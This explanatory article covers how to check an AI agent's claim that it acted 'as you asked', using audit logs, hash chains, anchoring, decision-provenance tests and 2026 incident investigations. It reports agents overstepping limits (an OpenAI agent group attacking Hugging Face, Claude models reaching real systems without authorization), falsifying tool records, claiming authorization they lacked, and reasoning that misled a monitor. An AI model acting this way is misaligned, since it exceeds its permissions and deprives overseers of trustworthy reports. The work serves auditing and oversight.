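Anyone can apply these methods to a model with published weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, for instance, sets out to reproduce a small J-lens example on an open model. Outsiders can check the technique this way, but to learn how a closed model chose supplier A, they depend on the developer, which holds the weights and usually decides which transcripts to examine and which findings to publish. For the system card, Anthropic also supplied the autoencoder and the investigator model.

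With access to the internals, outside evaluators could randomly sample transcripts, including ones no monitor had flagged, and estimate how often a model represents approval the user never gave. They could test the released version of the model and choose their own control prompts without showing them to the developer in advance. They could also check whether suppressing a feature labelled "list position" changes the model's choices.

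The developer could run the model on its own machines for the evaluators without handing over the weights. It could accept pairs of prompts from them and let them specify which activations to record or replace. The evaluators would still need the exact text the model received before it placed the order, and assurance that the developer was running the same model.

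## What logs and other records can prove

The purchasing agent's log may contain the sentence "As you asked, I chose the faster one." If the log is unaltered, it proves that the agent wrote those words at that point in the run, but not that the office manager asked for anything or that speed decided the order. An audit trail, the ordered record of a run, can help test those claims if it contains more than the agent's own account.

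### What a useful record contains

The four claims in "as you asked" need different evidence:

| Item in the record | Claim it helps to test | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original messages | The user said it | Look for the words the agent attributes to the user |
| The full model input, with role labels | The user said it; it changed the decision | Check that the instruction reached the model, and restore the context window for a rerun |
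| Model version and settings | It changed the decision | Rerun the same model under the same conditions |
| Tool calls | What the user said covered the action | Compare the exact action with the user's words |
| Tool results | The stated reason is true | Check the facts the agent cites, such as A's delivery time |
| Approvals, with the text on the user's screen | The user said it; what the user said covered the action | See what the user agreed to, and when |
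| The stated reason and any chain of thought | The stated reason is true | Work out what else should hold if the reason is true, and test that |

The last item, the agent's own account, can help an investigator decide what to test, but it isn't proof of its own accuracy. The other items mostly provide material for further tests of the two claims about how the model decided.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log format that covers much of this list. It stores eight fields for each action: the tool call the model proposed, the verdict of any automated guardrail, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the versions of its software and, for work passed between agents, who requested it. The "intent" field holds the action the model proposed, which may differ from what the user intended. No field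 is reserved for the user's original message, so an investigator checking an agent's claim that it acted "as you asked" would need to get that message from elsewhere.

Separate fields make a long log easier to search. In a test with planted failures, a text search for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, so the test shows the advantage under favourable conditions.

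*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) adds links between log entries. A decision links to the model output behind it, which links to the retrieved passages and then to the source documents, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. But the links show only what the software recorded as an input. If the harness links every order to the office manager's message because the message was in the context window, the link will exist whether or not the model used the message.

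### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint covers both its content and that stored value:

h_i = H(entry_i ‖ h_{i−1}),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Suppose the office manager asked only for a comparison, but the agent placed an order. With invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer), the log might look like this:

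| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: "Compare toner suppliers. I prefer fast delivery." | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tool call: order ten cartridges from A | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Agent: "As you asked, I ordered from the faster one." | b204 | 59fa |

After a complaint, someone changes the first entry to "Order toner from the faster supplier." Its fingerprint becomes, say, e93d, which doesn't match the 7c1e stored in entry 2. An investigator who recomputes the fingerprints finds the mismatch.

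The person could hide the change by recomputing all three fingerprints. Anyone who controls the whole log can do this, and the rewritten chain will pass every internal check. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the remaining two entries still form a valid chain.

External anchoring makes such a rewrite detectable. The operator regularly publishes the latest fingerprint in a place where the operator can't change it, such as an independent timestamping service. If the operator published 59fa before the complaint, the rewritten chain will end in a different value and the investigator will notice.

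The Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. It groups events into batches, then hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root, M_t. The recorder combines it with the value for the previous batch,

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

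and publishes R_t with a pointer to its predecessor, but none of the log's contents. To check one event in a batch of 100, an investigator needs about seven other fingerprints and can do without the other 99 events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each type of tampering. They also tested a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people.

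| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With Merkle tree | With Merkle tree and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Checking the chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later event existed to reveal them. It also missed every fork, because both versions were internally consistent. Only a comparison with the published value showed which version the operator had committed to.

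AuditWeave detected all 2,000 alterations in its test, 500 each of edits, deletions, reorderings and insertions. Nakrani presents this as a check that the software works, since detection follows from the way a hash chain is built. AuditWeave has no external anchor, so the result doesn't show that it would detect someone rebuilding the entire chain.

These protections take little computing time. AuditWeave takes 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 to add it to an ordinary list, and it checked 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. The Flight Recorder takes 47.6 microseconds to record a typical event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. Its paper describes the full 48 or so microseconds as added time, but the difference is about 27. Either figure is far smaller than the time for a language model call, which is usually at least tens of milliseconds.

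Anchoring also costs money. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more, but they leave less time for someone who takes over the machine to rewrite events that the operator hasn't yet anchored. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a window of 100 seconds. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record keeper. For a company's internal audits, the researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

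### False entries and missing entries

Neither chaining nor anchoring prevents someone from writing a false entry. If the harness files the main agent's message under the user's label, the chain preserves the wrong label and the anchor proves that nobody changed it later, which could make the mistake look more credible. Nakrani explicitly assumes honest recording, and Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

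An agent under investigation can falsify its own records. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of falsified tool records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The false records the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain applied to those transcripts afterwards would have made later changes detectable, but it would not have identified the records that were already false.

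The chain also can't reveal an action that bypasses the part of the harness that does the recording, because an action that was never recorded leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise integrity for recorded events but not a complete record. They suggest making the recorder harder to bypass by running it in a protected area of the processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but the prototype doesn't do this.

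An investigator can sometimes find omissions by comparing two independent records. If a supplier received two orders from an agent and the agent's log contains one, something is missing. Signed authorization records can serve the same purpose. METR used this method on a larger scale to study agents that had communicated on an unauthorized message board. Its investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the actions that produced them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

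Investigators can also overlook records that exist. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January. The company found the incident in August while gathering material for METR, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

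### Which records governed the decision

Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts that governed an action, as distinct from material the agent merely retrieved. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, defines it with two sets. *G* contains the records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the decision, and *C* contains the records the agent cites as governing it. Every cited record must be one that truly governs:

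C ⊆ G.

If the decision needs every governing record to justify it, the agent must also cite all of them:

G ⊆ C.

Suppose the office manager's preference for speed and the operator's current spending limit both govern the toner order. An agent that cites the preference and last year's draft purchasing policy fails the first condition, because the draft governs nothing. An agent that cites only the preference meets the first condition but fails the second, because it omits the spending limit. The order may be correct in either case.

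Salas built MATRIX, software that wraps a language model, records policies, facts, tasks and evidence, and enforces rules about how they connect. The first experiment used five invented requests to an institution and 13 records, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, handled each request three times with different random seeds. In the direct workflow, it searched the records and then gave an action with citations. In the governed workflows, the model also judged in a separate step which records applied, and the software attached those records to the decision.

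| Workflow | Runs with the expected action | Runs citing a record that didn't govern |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Governed when the model signals a need | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Always governed | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Checking only the actions would have shown no difference. All six errors in the direct workflow came from two requests that no record governed: a harmless change to an internal theme and a biometric proposal that no policy resolved. *G* was empty, so any citation was wrong, but Phi-4 cited something anyway. An agent might similarly write "as you asked" when nobody had asked.

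The design explains part of the improvement. For the theme change, the model never signalled a need for governance, so that workflow retrieved no records and had none to cite. Apart from a shared planning step, it also used 21 model calls, compared with 15 in the direct workflow. Salas acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra judging step from the effect of recording its result.

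In another test, the agent said it had finished a data-processing agreement but lacked the required evidence. The direct workflow accepted the claim in all three runs, even though the model had reviewed its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open until it received valid evidence. This outcome was almost guaranteed, because the test supplied the unsupported claim and the direct workflow had no independent check. Still, it illustrates why audit trails should store an agent's statement that it did something as a claim and attach the proof separately.

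MATRIX also records which work depends on which rule. When a privacy rule changed, MATRIX repeated one of six tasks in each of three runs, while a comparison workflow with no record of dependencies repeated all six each time. Both workflows ended up to date. If the office manager withdrew the preference for speed, a similar record would show which pending orders relied on it. The test covered only one change, and both workflows received notice of it.

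The most informative result is the failure of MATRIX, software that can block a decision when a required type of record is missing. On Salas's own cases, it blocked all 12 runs with missing records and none of the 120 complete ones. Salas then tested it on 30 cases that AI agents had written independently of the rule, and AI reviewers judged whether each case was complete. MATRIX blocked all 23 incomplete cases (sensitivity 1.00), but also all seven complete ones (specificity 0.00). Software that blocked everything would have scored the same. A repaired version, tested on 40 cases, let through only three of the 20 complete ones. MATRIX had applied its rule exactly, but the rule didn't fit cases that Salas hadn't written.

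The experiments in *Correct Is Not Governed* show that an agent can take the expected action and cite the wrong basis for it, but not how often this happens in real organisations. Salas, the paper's only author, also made most of the test cases, and the repeated seeds don't count as independent tasks. Salas calls for tests that other people write and review.

### Correct citations and causes

A citation that meets both conditions doesn't show what caused the decision. Suppose the office manager's preference is the only record that governs the choice of supplier, and the agent cites it. The cited records then match the governing records (C = G), even if the agent took the first offer in the list.

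When an agent has to cite its records before it acts, the software can ensure that the user's preference is in the model's input when it chooses, but it can't make the model rely on that preference. Testing whether the model relied on it still requires a rerun, with the usual limits.

### Inferring motives from transcripts

Two investigations in 2026 had unusually full records, including the models' chains of thought. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In July, the company reported that the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed the systems were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

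In the fuller assessment of three of the incidents, the investigators read the chains of thought, interrupted copies of the runs to ask questions, reran the models from edited transcripts, and examined internal activations. They trust the first two methods most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and are less certain about the other two. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the July correction, since both preferred methods depend on the model's own account. Where an AI grader scored the results, the investigators have the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, which supports using the reruns.

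The closest case to an agent falsely saying "as you asked" involves Claude Opus 4.7. The model had identified a system as belonging to a real company but treated it as part of its exercise. When investigators asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that the authorization did not cover one. The follow-up was leading, so these answers are weak evidence of what the model had represented earlier.

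The reruns give better evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the system in about 69% of unmodified reruns and 67% of reruns with added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and a direct message forbidding access lowered it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on whether access seemed permitted than on whether the company was real.

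Claude Mythos 5's chain of thought repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but this stated belief explained less of its behavior. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool results one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. At one decision point, added evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of unauthorized actions stayed near 45%. The model abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the system was real.

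Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task. Internal readings suggested that the model had doubts it hadn't expressed, but Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive on their own. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

A transcript records what a model did once, so it cannot establish that the model reliably respects a limit. In another incident, an internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When investigators reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs.

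A chain of thought can also mislead the reader of a log. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. An agent's reasoning may persuade human investigators too, so it makes sense for them to study the actions first.

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They concluded that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the evaluation scored answers, and less by a wish to steal them. The agents' messages and chains of thought supported this conclusion, as did their circumstances. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and stolen answers would not have helped with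 that.

This inference is stronger than one based on self-reports alone, but the investigators couldn't test it with reruns because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable to the agents' reasoning.

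It is also unclear how far the agents were following instructions, since many received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour, but METR's investigation didn't cover this. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. A transcript can't show this because it begins after training has ended.

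### What the rules ask for

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it reaches the market, and oversee its operation. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

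"High-risk" is a legal category that covers, for example, some uses in hiring and credit, so an agent that only buys toner probably falls outside it. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. An operator could log the office manager's message and the order that followed without testing whether the message caused the order.

More detailed advice comes from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* sets out four levels of logging:

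- Tier 0 keeps almost no data about decisions and relies on human oversight.
- Tier 1 records inputs, tool use and outcomes, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened but not necessarily why.
- Tier 2 adds reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call.
- Tier 3 adds fuller context, tamper-evident storage and real-time monitoring.

FINOS considers Tier 3 sufficient for Article 12 and the lowest two tiers insufficient for high-risk systems, but its interpretation doesn't bind regulators. FINOS also recommends that outsiders be able to verify the records without privileged access to the provider's systems, because otherwise they would have to trust the operator.

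The advice on reasoning conflicts with the design of the Agent Flight Recorder, which deliberately excludes chains of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Some providers also hide it, which makes a complete Tier 3 record impossible. Reasoning is still worth keeping for attribution claims where it is available, as long as the record labels it as the agent's account and not as the cause of the decision.

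### Privacy and cost

The full model input is the most useful record for a rerun and often the most sensitive. It can include everything the office manager typed, along with emails, contracts and customer details that the agent read. FINOS recommends Tier 0 when the risk of a leak outweighs the value of an audit. An operator who chooses Tier 0 loses most of the evidence needed to test an "as you asked" claim later.

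One compromise, which AuditWeave allows, is to store a document's fingerprint and leave the document where it is. If the supplier later produces its offer, an investigator can use the fingerprint to check whether it is the version the agent's log refers to. If every copy has disappeared, the investigator can't recover the contents from the fingerprint.

The Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. But the operator derives those keys from a single key for the whole batch, so a court that compels disclosure of the batch key can read every event in the batch. Destroying the relevant keys can erase data without breaking the hash chain, though Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this satisfies European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

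The order in which an operator deletes records also matters. If the operator erases the office manager's messages after a month but keeps the agent's reports for years, the agent's claim that it acted "as you asked" will outlast the messages that could refute it. Operators should therefore keep the messages and approvals behind a report for at least as long as the report.

Chaining and anchoring cost little, but generating extra reasoning, storing long inputs and reading them later are expensive. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Checking a toner order would cost far less. An operator could keep the office manager's messages, the tool call and the agent's report for every purchase, and save the full model input only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.
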